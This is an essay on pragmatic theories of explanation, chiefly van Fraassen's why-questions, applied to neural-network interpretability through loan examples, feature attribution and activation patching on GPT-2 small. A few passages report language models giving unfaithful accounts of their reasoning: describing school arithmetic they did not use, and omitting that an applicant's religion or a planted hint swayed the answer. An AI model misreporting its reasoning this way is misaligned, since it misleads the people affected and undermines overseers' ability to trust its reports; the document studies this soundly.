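# Pragmatic and audience-relative theories of explanation applied to neural network interpretability

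## Neural networks, explanations and the people who ask for them

Interpretability is the effort to explain what neural networks do and why they do it. Philosophers have argued for much longer about what an explanation is, and pragmatic theories hold that it depends partly on the question, the audience and the context. On such a theory, there is no single explanation of why a bank's network rejected a loan application, only answers to particular people's questions about the rejection. An answer that satisfies the engineer who built the network may be useless to the applicant.

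### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers describing a case into one or more output scores by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, which are the same for every input. It then adds the products and a constant together, and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation, which varies with the input.

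An invented lender uses a network small enough to work by hand. Its two inputs are the length of the loan in years and the applicant's savings in thousands of dollars. It has one layer of two units. One unit subtracts 2 from the loan length, and the other subtracts the savings from 3. Both replace a negative result with zero. The output score is the sum of the two activations minus 1, and the lender refuses the loan if the score is above zero. An applicant with $1,000 saved asks for a four-year loan. Both activations are 2, so the score is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the lender refuses.

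Working networks are far larger, and nobody chooses their weights. A training program adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. *DeFi TrustBoost* (2025) describes a network trained on small-business loan data that outputs either "fund" or "reject". A language model such as Claude is also a network, and its output scores rank the possible next words of a text.

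The owner of a network can read every weight and every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Explanations are still needed, partly because the full calculation establishes that the score is 3 without showing which inputs mattered most or what would have led to an approval. Working those out takes a minute in the invented network, but with billions of weights it is not feasible by inspection. The units in such a large network also rarely stand for anything as tidy as "loan too long", and many respond to several unrelated things at once. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

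### The kinds of explanation on offer

Most methods produce post-hoc explanations, which means that they take a finished model and leave its workings as they are.

Input attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes two popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one case. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributed. If SHAP compares the refused applicant with someone who has $3,000 saved and wants a two-year loan, whose score is −1, the gap between their scores is 4, and SHAP assigns 2 to the loan length and 2 to the savings. If the other person has the same $3,000 but wants a three-year loan, the shares are 1 for the loan length and 2 for the savings. Both results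 are correct, and they differ because the refused applicant is being compared with a different person.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a letter that a loan applicant might receive, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explain a machine-learning model's refusal. The letter lists the 48-month term as the strongest factor (approved applicants averaged around 18 months) and a low checking account balance as the second. It then advises the applicant to ask for a shorter loan. That advice goes beyond attribution, because changing the top-ranked factor may not be enough to change the decision.

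A counterfactual explanation addresses the advice directly by describing a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The invented lender would have approved a three-year loan with $3,000 saved, or a two-year loan with $2,000 saved. Shortening the loan by any amount would not have been enough on its own, because the low savings keep the score at 1 or above. There are usually many counterfactuals, and the network does not determine which of them is worth telling a given applicant.

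Neither method describes what happens between input and output. For that, researchers look for features, patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept. The usual picture of a feature is a direction in the space of activations, so that the state of a layer is roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength on the present input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations in this form, from a very large stock of directions but with only a few in use at a time. They then label a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of what a feature can explain. The company's researchers found that declining to answer was the default in its model Claude, and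 that a feature for "known entities" suppressed the default when a question concerned, say, the basketball player Michael Jordan. When they activated such features artificially for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model wrote that Batkin plays chess. Not every feature holds up this well. The survey by Barez and colleagues warns that many of those that sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal part in the output.

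A mechanistic explanation accounts for a network's behaviour by its internal components and how they interact. A typical one describes a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The standard example is a language model completing a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic found that the model first activated features for Texas, which led to Austin, rather than recalling the whole answer from memory. When its researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This method is a relative of activation patching, in which one replaces an internal state and watches the output. *MicroLens* (2026) reports the same result from the same swap in the small open model Gemma-3-4B. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated part of the search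 and tested their program on 100 questions of this form in another small model. It recovered the intermediate step in 97. Suppressing that step made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

So the model does take the intermediate step, at least for simple questions of this form. But Anthropic cautions that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

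A much easier way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and will also describe afterwards how they reached the answer. But these explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the network computes. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it did this, Claude described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1.

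In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers and changed one detail of an application at a time. In one pair of applications to Claude Sonnet 4, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed the decision. The model never cited religion in its written reasoning. Instead, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as acceptable in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when a decision flipped, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

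It is harder to say how common such omissions are. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect experiments in which researchers plant a hint in the question, though they also cite a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A model's own account is evidence about its computation that still needs to be checked.

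### Explanation without an audience

The best-known twentieth-century theories of explanation defined it without reference to an audience. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive a statement of it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. For example, one can derive where Mars will be next month from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. The derivation shows that its position was to be expected. In his later work, Wesley Salmon held that an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that cause an event, such as the paths of two billiard balls to a collision. Hempel and Salmon knew that a derivation from general relativity enlightens a physicist and baffles most other people, but they considered this a fact about communication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century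 Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they assumed that explanation has a core that one can specify without mentioning anybody's interests or beliefs.

On Hempel's account, a neural network seems easy to explain because its weights and inputs entail its score, much as Newton's laws and the starting conditions entail the position of Mars. The fit is loose, since the weights are facts about one artefact and not laws of nature. Mattioli and colleagues note that early expert systems such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs, reached their conclusions by applying explicit rules, so a physician could follow the reasoning as well as the advice. A modern network's score can also be derived from its weights and inputs, but the derivation doesn't use intelligible rules.

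A flagpole example shows that derivation alone is not a complete theory of explanation. If the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ, and this derivation seems to explain the shadow. But one can also derive the pole's height from the shadow, as h = s tan θ. This second derivation satisfies every condition Hempel laid down, yet hardly anyone would accept that the shadow's length explains the pole's height. The same problem arises with the invented network. From the score of 3, the weights and the $1,000 of savings, one can soundly deduce that the applicant asked for a four-year loan, but the deduction doesn't explain why the applicant wanted four years.

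Salmon responded that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Bas van Fraassen, whose theory treats explanations as answers to why-questions, instead located the asymmetry in the context in which someone asks. Everyone agrees that whether an explanation is understood depends on the audience. The disagreement is over whether the audience and context belong in the account of what an explanation is, or only in advice on how to deliver one. Showing that a physicist and a layperson want different things from an explanation does not settle this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes advocates of pragmatic theories for tending to argue as though it did.

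### Two meanings of "pragmatic"

The word "pragmatic" causes confusion here because a pragmatic approach ordinarily aims at practical results, while a pragmatic theory of explanation holds that explanation depends on context and audience. Such a theory need not be practical. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) let the user of an AI system specify the kind of explanation wanted, and they distinguish the two meanings of "pragmatic" in a footnote.

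A theory of explanation can be pragmatic in the sense of serving practical goals without being pragmatic in the sense of depending on context, and vice versa. Hempel's theory links explanation to prediction, a clearly practical goal, but makes no reference to who is asking. Van Fraassen's theory does depend on context, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he shifts between the two meanings. He argues that explanation belongs to the application of science, a practical matter, and uses this to motivate a theory on which explanation is relative to context.

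Interpretability researchers mostly use "pragmatic" to mean practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems on which it can measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with a case from Anthropic's research in which a simple intervention on a model's activations worked better than more complex methods. This position is compatible with Hempel's view that a correct explanation is correct for everybody.

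### Five parties to one refusal

Several parties might want the invented lender's refusal explained. The engineer who maintains the network suspects a fault and wants to know which component pushed the score up, and whether it does so for other applicants too. The applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan. A regulator wants to know whether the lender has given the applicant the reasons that the law requires. An auditor wants evidence about the pattern across thousands of decisions, because a preference of 3.7 percentage points for some religions cannot be seen in a single refusal letter. An explanation might also be submitted to an automated checker, a program that accepts or rejects a stated claim about the network by a fixed procedure. For example, the checker would accept the claim that the network refuses every four-year loan, whatever the savings, because a four-year loan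 gives the first unit an activation of 2, the other unit cannot go below zero, and the score therefore cannot fall below 1.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists four groups, including the operators who use a system's output in their work and the "subjects" of its decisions. In this and other lists, the groups differ in what they know as well as in what they want. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), staff who use AI in finance typically don't need a network's full mechanics, but they do need something they can put in a file note or use to answer a regulator. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes lawyers who were used to facts and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of passages of text with the influential fragments marked.

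There is a reasonable case that one account of a network can serve all five parties. Everything they want to know about how the invented network reached its decision follows from the same few weights, so a person who understood those weights completely could answer each party in turn. A follower of Hempel or Salmon would call this one explanation presented in five ways. But the weights also entail countless truths that nobody wants, including the backward deduction of the loan length, and which truths are useful depends on what the parties ask.

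A single explanation can also be true, pass a check and still fail the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had language models explain refusals made by systems of explicit rules, not by networks. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred them. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that their assets were too high and cited the right regulation. A family that acted on this explanation and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. The invented loan applicant is in the same position, because the four-year term and the low savings are each enough for a refusal.

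Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% left the person unable to get a different outcome by changing only what the explanation cited. The strongest of the 20 models tested did much better, offering a way to a different outcome in 92 to 99% of the refusals that had several reasons. Arunkumar V's test of language models as judges of the explanations bears more directly on the question of a single account. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges passed nearly all the explanations, including the useless ones. A strong judge could tell useful explanations from useless ones when asked whether acting on them would work.

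## Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Arunkumar V's language-model judges reached different verdicts on the same explanations depending on which question they had to answer. Bas van Fraassen's theory, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), makes that dependence part of the definition of an explanation. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a statement explains something only in relation to the question it answers. Van Fraassen argues that even an omniscient being's information, though enough to answer every why-question, would not by itself be an explanation, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to somebody else.

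Van Fraassen wanted to solve two problems that earlier theories had not solved. One is the asymmetry of the flagpole and its shadow. The other is that scientists sometimes reject a request for explanation even though it falls within the subject of their theory. Aristotelians asked Galileo's followers why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, a question physicists now reject. Chemists explained the qualities of compounds before Lavoisier, in the nineteenth century stopped thinking these needed explanation, and later began explaining them again.

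### What Bromberger and Belnap supplied

Sylvain Bromberger had already treated requests for explanation as questions of the form "Why P?", where P is a statement, and recognized that such a question presupposes P. If an electrical conductor did not warp during a short circuit, the question of why it warped has no answer, and the right response is to say that it didn't warp.

Bengt Hansson argued in unpublished work from 1974 that Bromberger's form, "Why P?", is too coarse because it doesn't distinguish between questions that need different answers. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why it was Adam who ate it, why it was the apple that he ate, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was handing it back, but a poor one if the alternative was eating some other fruit in the garden.

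Bromberger thought that an answer to a why-question cites a general rule together with its exceptions. For example, "Grünbaum" has an umlaut because English borrowed the name from German, and no English word has an umlaut unless it came from a language that spells it with one. In a note to *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a reprint of part of the book, van Fraassen suggests that Bromberger needed such elaborate rules only because he had left out the unspoken "rather than".

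Van Fraassen took the idea of a direct answer from Nuel Belnap's logic of questions. A direct answer gives just enough information to settle a question completely. A presupposition of a question is anything that all its direct answers imply, and a correction denies a presupposition. For example, "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or the white one?" has two direct answers. Both imply that you wore one of the hats, so "Neither" is a correction.

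### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with a triple,

Q = (P, X, R)

where P is the topic, the fact that the question asks about. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor can serve as a reason. The words of a question seldom state all three, so the context has to supply the rest.

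His main example is set in a power station. A short circuit produces a momentary current of a million amps, and a horizontal conductor warps. The topic of the question "Why is this conductor warped?" is the proposition that it is warped. Someone asking this may want to know why this conductor warped when another kept its shape, or why this one warped rather than keeping its shape.

The relevance relation can vary too. Someone who wants the events that led up to the warping might accept an answer about human error, or about moisture in a switch. Someone who already knows those events may want the standing conditions that allowed them to warp the metal, such as a magnetic field. Here physics gives a precise answer. The vertical part of the earth's field is about 0.00005 tesla and the conductor is 2 metres long, so the force on it is

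0.00005 × 2 × 1,000,000 = 100 newtons.

The conductor has a mass of half a kilogram, so this force would accelerate it at 200 metres per second squared, about twenty times the acceleration due to gravity. The calculation would not help a third person who supposed, perhaps mistakenly, that the warping had a function in the station and asked what that function was.

The contrast class and the relevance relation R are not fully independent. Someone might ask about the circumstances that led Adam to eat an apple rather than a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. The same person might ask about the motives that led him to eat it rather than refuse. R therefore relates a possible reason to the topic and the contrast class together, not to the topic alone.

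Van Fraassen borrows the example of a fatal road accident from the philosopher N. R. Hanson to show how far the choice of relevant factors depends on the person asking. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen says that in a certain sense these answers do not combine into one complete cause. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says that with a clear view the accident need not have happened. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says the same about better brakes. Nobody can vary the brakes and hold them fixed at the same time. Still, both claims can be true, and a single description of the accident could support both, so the argument shows that the two people make different comparisons but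 not that they need different facts.

A follower of Hempel can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a contrast class only specifies more exactly which fact needs explaining, and that no traditional theory denies that people are curious about different facts. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* goes further, arguing that the contrastive reading and the plain "Why P?" can and should mean the same thing. The relevance relation is the more radical part of van Fraassen's theory. It implies that whether a statement explains a fact can depend on the questioner's interests, even after everyone has agreed on exactly which fact needs explaining.

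### Direct answers and their presuppositions

A direct answer to a why-question has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". Van Fraassen calls A the core of the answer and requires it to be relevant, meaning that it bears the relation R to the pair (P, X). The whole answer is true exactly if P is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true.

This gives "because" a surprisingly weak meaning. The word signals only that A is the kind of reason the question asked for, and doesn't assert a cause or a necessary connection. Suppose a friend asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven. If the friend wants the events leading up to it, van Fraassen can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If the friend wants a motive, he would say that he had no real reason, and that the clatter had woken him and he got up from habit. He mentions the clatter in both answers, but uses "because"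 only in the first, where the friend asked for that kind of reason.

Applying Belnap's definition of a presupposition to these answers, van Fraassen finds that a why-question presupposes exactly the following:

- its topic is true;
- no other member of its contrast class is true;
- at least one proposition that bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class is true.

If both conductors warped, for example, it is a mistake to ask why this one warped rather than that one.

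Van Fraassen separates whether a question arises from whether its presuppositions are true, because people have to decide whether to take up a question before they know all the facts. Whether it arises depends on the background knowledge K, the body of theory and factual information accepted in the context where someone asks it. A question arises if K implies that the topic is true and its alternatives are false, and K does not imply that any presupposition is false. K need not imply which answer is correct, so a question can arise when nobody knows the answer. It can even arise when a presupposition is false, if the people concerned share the mistake. K depends on who the questioner and audience are, which is one of the main ways the audience enters the theory. Peter Achinstein's rival theory begins with the act of explaining something to someone.

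### Rejected questions

Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and few of them do. A mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when his brothers do not. "Because he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer, although Hempel's theory requires an explanation to make the disease probable and this one doesn't. If everyone at the mayor's country club has a history of untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he has paresis when the other members do not, the same answer is useless because it applies to all of them. Both questions have the same topic, but the answer works only for the first because their contrast classes differ.

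Van Fraassen compares this with asking why a uranium atom decayed at one moment rather than a later one. Physicists who believe atomic theory is complete hold that nothing singles out that moment. Their K therefore implies the question has no true answer, so they are right to reject the question.

Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, treats the country-club question as rejected in the same way, because medical knowledge implies that it cannot have an answer. This seems hasty, since van Fraassen himself writes that medical science is incomplete and that researchers hope to find the answer some day. If K leaves open that some difference between the mayor and the other members is responsible, then the question does arise by his definition, and doctors cannot answer it yet. This reading makes the theory more useful, because the theory then separates questions that should be rejected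 from questions that need more research.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen uses the relevance relation to deal with asymmetry. He adapts an example from Aristotle, in which a father asks his son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb" sounds impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but it is a sensible answer if the two of them are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

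Two statements can be deducible from each other and still describe different kinds of factors. Every chemical element has its own atomic structure and its own spectrum of emitted light, so a physicist can deduce either from the other. But if someone asks for a reason that concerns atomic structure, only the statement about structure can be relevant. This creates a technical problem, because logicians often treat two propositions as identical if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Given atomic theory, the statements about structure and spectrum would then be a single proposition, which could not be both relevant and irrelevant. Van Fraassen is inclined to give up this way of identifying propositions.

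If asymmetries come from the context, a change of context should sometimes reverse them. Van Fraassen calls this a crucial test of his account, and he wrote a short story to show that the account passes it.

A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 to mark where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because the queen would have been 175 years old that year. Given the position of the sun, the height of the tower explains the length of the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the tower marks where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In her story, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height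 of the tower.

Kitcher and Salmon made the obvious reply that the Chevalier's desire for a shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. Van Fraassen had partly anticipated this, since he describes the story as a shift from one sort of cause to another, namely a person's desires. The story shows that an acceptable answer to "Why is the tower so high?" can mention the shadow if the questioner is asking about purposes, but not that the shadow could explain the height to someone asking how it was physically produced, which was the difficulty for Hempel. Cani, who defends the theory, concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted the problem and did not solve it in its original form. That concession is right, and it leaves open whether the direction of physical causes is independent of context.

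### Three tests of an answer

A direct answer can be relevant and true but still bad. In the power station example, if the question is what led up to the warping, even witches' spells count as possible reasons, because relevance concerns only the kind of factor. Van Fraassen therefore adds three tests for evaluating answers, though he says he is less confident in them than in the rest of the theory.

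Van Fraassen first considers how probable A is given the background knowledge K. If K implies that A is false, he rejects the answer. This is how a modern engineer can reject an answer that appeals to witches.

He then asks how far A favours the topic P over the other members of the contrast class. Anyone who asks why P is true already accepts P, so its probability given their background knowledge K is 1 and no answer could raise it. Van Fraassen therefore uses only a part of K, written K(Q), which contains general theory and some other facts but does not imply the outcome. An answer gets the highest marks if, together with K(Q), it implies the topic and rules out every alternative. Otherwise, its marks depend on how it redistributes the probabilities.

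An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Van Fraassen gives a schematic example with 1,000 alternatives, which a raffle can illustrate. Ten regulars among 1,000 entrants hold 99% of the tickets in equal shares, and one of them, Ann, wins. If someone asks why Ann won rather than anyone else, the answer is that the organisers reallocated the tickets just before the draw, giving Ann 9% and dividing the rest equally among the others. This lowered her chance of winning from 9.9% to 9%, but it made her far more likely to win than any other entrant, when before she had been level with the other nine regulars.

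| | Chance before the answer | Chance given the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| Each of the nine other regulars | 0.099 | about 0.00091 |
| Each of the 990 other entrants | about 0.00001 | about 0.00091 |

The answer lowers Ann's chance of winning from 9.9% to 9%. But before it, nine other people were as likely to win as she was, and after it, she is about 99 times as likely to win as anyone else. So it is a telling answer to why Ann won rather than another entrant, although it gives no reason to expect her to win.

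For van Fraassen, the topic's minimum odds against its rivals should go up, and the number of rivals at those minimum odds should go down. In this example the minimum odds rise from 1:1 to about 99:1, but the number of rivals at the minimum also rises, from 9 to 999. He clearly regards the example as a success, so the improvement in the odds must outweigh the increase in rivals at the minimum, but he gives no formula for weighing the two.

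Lowering the topic's probability can make an answer bad. Suppose someone sprays poison ivy with a defoliant that kills 90% of plants, and one plant survives. "Because it was sprayed" is a bad answer to why that plant is alive, since spraying shifts probability towards the alternative, that the plant is dead.

Overall probabilities can also hide favouring. In an example from Nancy Cartwright, Tom's chance of heart disease is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 given that he smokes. Yet smoking raises his chance from 1/8 to 1/6 if he exercises, and from 3/4 to 1 if he does not. The effect disappears in the total because smokers in this example exercise more than average. Van Fraassen therefore adds a rule that A favours the topic if it does so whichever of the relevant possibilities holds.

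The remaining test compares the answer with other possible answers to the same question. A rival may be more probable, or favour the topic more strongly, or make the original answer irrelevant by screening it off. A proposition S screens off A from P if A makes no further difference to the probability of P once S is given:

Prob(P given S and A) = Prob(P given S).

At one university, each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women had a lower admission rate overall because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Suppose Janet was refused by the history department, which refuses 80% of its applicants of either sex. "Because she applied to history" is a better answer to why she was refused than "because she is a woman", which seemed to explain it when we only had the overall rates. Once we know that she applied to history, learning that she is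 a woman doesn't change her 80% chance of refusal.

Van Fraassen limits this test in several ways. The proposition that does the screening has to be the core of an answer to the same question, so if the question asks for mechanical causes, information of another kind doesn't count against an answer. A screened-off answer may also be incomplete rather than irrelevant. "He received a heavy blow on the head" is still a good answer to why Peter is dead, even though a statement of the exact force of the blow would screen it off. And in a deterministic process, each earlier state is screened off by some other state that would be an equally good answer. He concludes only that an answer is better than another in some respect if it screens off the other and the other doesn't screen it off.

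Van Fraassen admits that his tests for evaluating answers are neither as complete nor as precise as one might wish. He gives no formula for how strongly an answer favours the topic, or for weighing that against the answer's probability, and he doubts that a single score would be worth having. He says that neither he nor the other authors he discusses can say much about how to choose K(Q), so he leaves the choice to context. He thinks these gaps do not threaten his solutions to the problems of rejection and asymmetry, which rest on the theory of questions and not on the tests. But the definition of a direct answer barely restricts R, which is why Kitcher and Salmon object that almost anything could count as an explanation. The tests, the part of the theory in which van Fraassen had least confidence, therefore have to exclude most of the bad answers.

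## Asking a neural network a why-question

The language model GPT-2 small usually favours "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On van Fraassen's theory, no one can answer why it does so until someone specifies a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. Researchers who study networks rarely use these terms, but they must choose all three before running an experiment.

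### The Mary and John circuit

GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It processes text in 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head takes information from earlier words and adds it to the model's representation of the current word.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences of this form with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the recipient's name (here Mary) scored an average of 3.56 higher than the giver's (here John), and it scored higher in 99.3% of them. Probabilities grow exponentially with scores, so a lead of 3.56 makes Mary e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as probable as John. The recipient's name had an average probability of only 49%, because many other words can follow "to".

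Working backwards from the output scores, Wang and colleagues traced Mary's lead to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Most of the work happens in three steps:

1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final "to", S-Inhibition Heads pick up the signal and steer later heads away from John.
3. Name Mover Heads attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it, which raises Mary's score.

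The circuit has four more classes of heads. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads detect the repetition through a different mechanism, and Negative Name Mover Heads lower Mary's score. Backup Name Mover Heads take over when the regular ones stop working. When the researchers disabled all the regular Name Mover Heads, Mary's lead fell by only 5%.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of Mary's lead. But it is not complete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left Mary's lead in one as much as 3.09 apart from her lead in the other. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes the task as the most replicated in research on finding circuits.

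### The contrast class is built into the measurement

The sentences with three unrelated names still call for a name after "to". Replacing a head's output with its average over these sentences therefore removes the information about which name should come next, but not that a name should come next. So the circuit explains why the model favoured Mary rather than John, but not why it favoured a name rather than "the".

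Measuring the difference between two scores has the same effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of every name. The difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John" stays the same, but "Mary" becomes e² ≈ 7 times as probable relative to "the". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, conclude that a head like this is important but does not belong in the circuit. They recommend the score difference partly because it leaves such heads out. A researcher who wanted to know why the model said "Mary" rather than "the" would need to include them, and could do so by measuring the probability of "Mary" on its own, or the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "the".

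The choice of alternatives also affects whether the question arises, because every alternative has to be false. "Why Mary rather than John?" meets this condition in 99.3% of the sentences. "Why Mary rather than any other word?" meets it less often, since the model must then rank Mary above every other word in its vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is about 80% accurate on the task. A stricter standard of success would explain why this figure is lower than 99.3%, although the two studies may also have used different sentences.

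Other standard tasks have contrast classes too. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), researchers study gender bias by comparing "he" with "she", and grammatical agreement by comparing a pool of plural verbs with a pool of singular ones, about 1,100 pairs in all.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the usual way to find out which components matter. The scores below are invented for illustration.

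1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save its activations. Mary leads John by 3.0.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which is the same except that Mary gives the drink. John is now the sensible answer, and Mary's lead is −1.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run. Mary's lead is now 2.0.
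4. Express the change as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75

5. Repeat this for every other head.

Restoring this one head closes three quarters of the gap.

The clean prompt fixes the topic P, which is that the model favours Mary here. The contrast class X depends on which scores the researcher subtracts, which gives "rather than John", and on the corrupted prompt, which gives "here rather than there". The relevance relation R depends on what the researcher overwrites in step 3, because patching only attention heads can only give an answer about attention heads.

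The formula in step 4 resembles van Fraassen's test of how far an answer favours the topic. In the example, the patch changes the odds of Mary against John from about 1:2.7 to about 7.4:1. The corrupted prompt plays much the same role as K(Q), the part of the background knowledge that doesn't already imply the outcome. Van Fraassen left the choice of K(Q) to context, but a researcher has to choose a corrupted prompt before patching. If the corrupted prompt doesn't change Mary's lead, the denominator is zero and the effect is undefined. This is the right result, because the question then falsely presupposes that Mary leads by more on the original prompt than on the corrupted one.

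### Changing the corrupted prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching only traces the difference between the two prompts. Their examples, adapted to this sentence, show how much the choice matters:

| Corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Who receives the drink | Components that track the recipient's name and position |
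| Alice and John … John gave | The recipient's name | Components that represent which name it is |
| Mary and John … Alice gave | No name is repeated | Components that depend on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Carol gave | All the names | Nearly every component involved |

Experiments support this. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the score difference, patching detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method detected all three.

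In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect for the four Induction Heads. One of them ranks second in importance when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, but none is in the top 26 when the corrupted prompt swaps the original names. These heads help detect a repeated name, which a swapped prompt still contains.

The direction of patching also matters. The steps above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is needed. For one Name Mover Head, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring it raised Mary's lead by 2.575, the most of any head, while corrupting it lowered her lead by only 0.294. In van Fraassen's terms, the two tests differ in R, because the prompts and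 scores are the same but the researcher is looking for a sufficient component in the first and a necessary one in the second.

### Changing the kind of reason

The relevance relation can vary much more widely than this, even if the topic is still that "Mary" outscores "John" at the end of the sentence.

If someone asks which **input words** are responsible, one answer is that "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then rated the giver's name as more likely than the recipient's in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

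Someone who asks about internal components can be told about the heads that detect the repetition, steer attention away from John and copy the other name.

A question about **training examples** asks which text the model learned this pattern from. People usually give things to someone else, and the training text presumably contained many sentences that reflect this. Wang and colleagues studied only the finished model, so their experiments provide no evidence about which sentences mattered.

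A fact about the training text can also be relevant to one topic but not to a closely related one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searched five small models for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence, using words that were common or rare in the training text. The search returned larger circuits for rare words. But connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the models computed the answer differently. Word frequency therefore helps explain why the search returned a particular circuit, but apparently not how the model copies.

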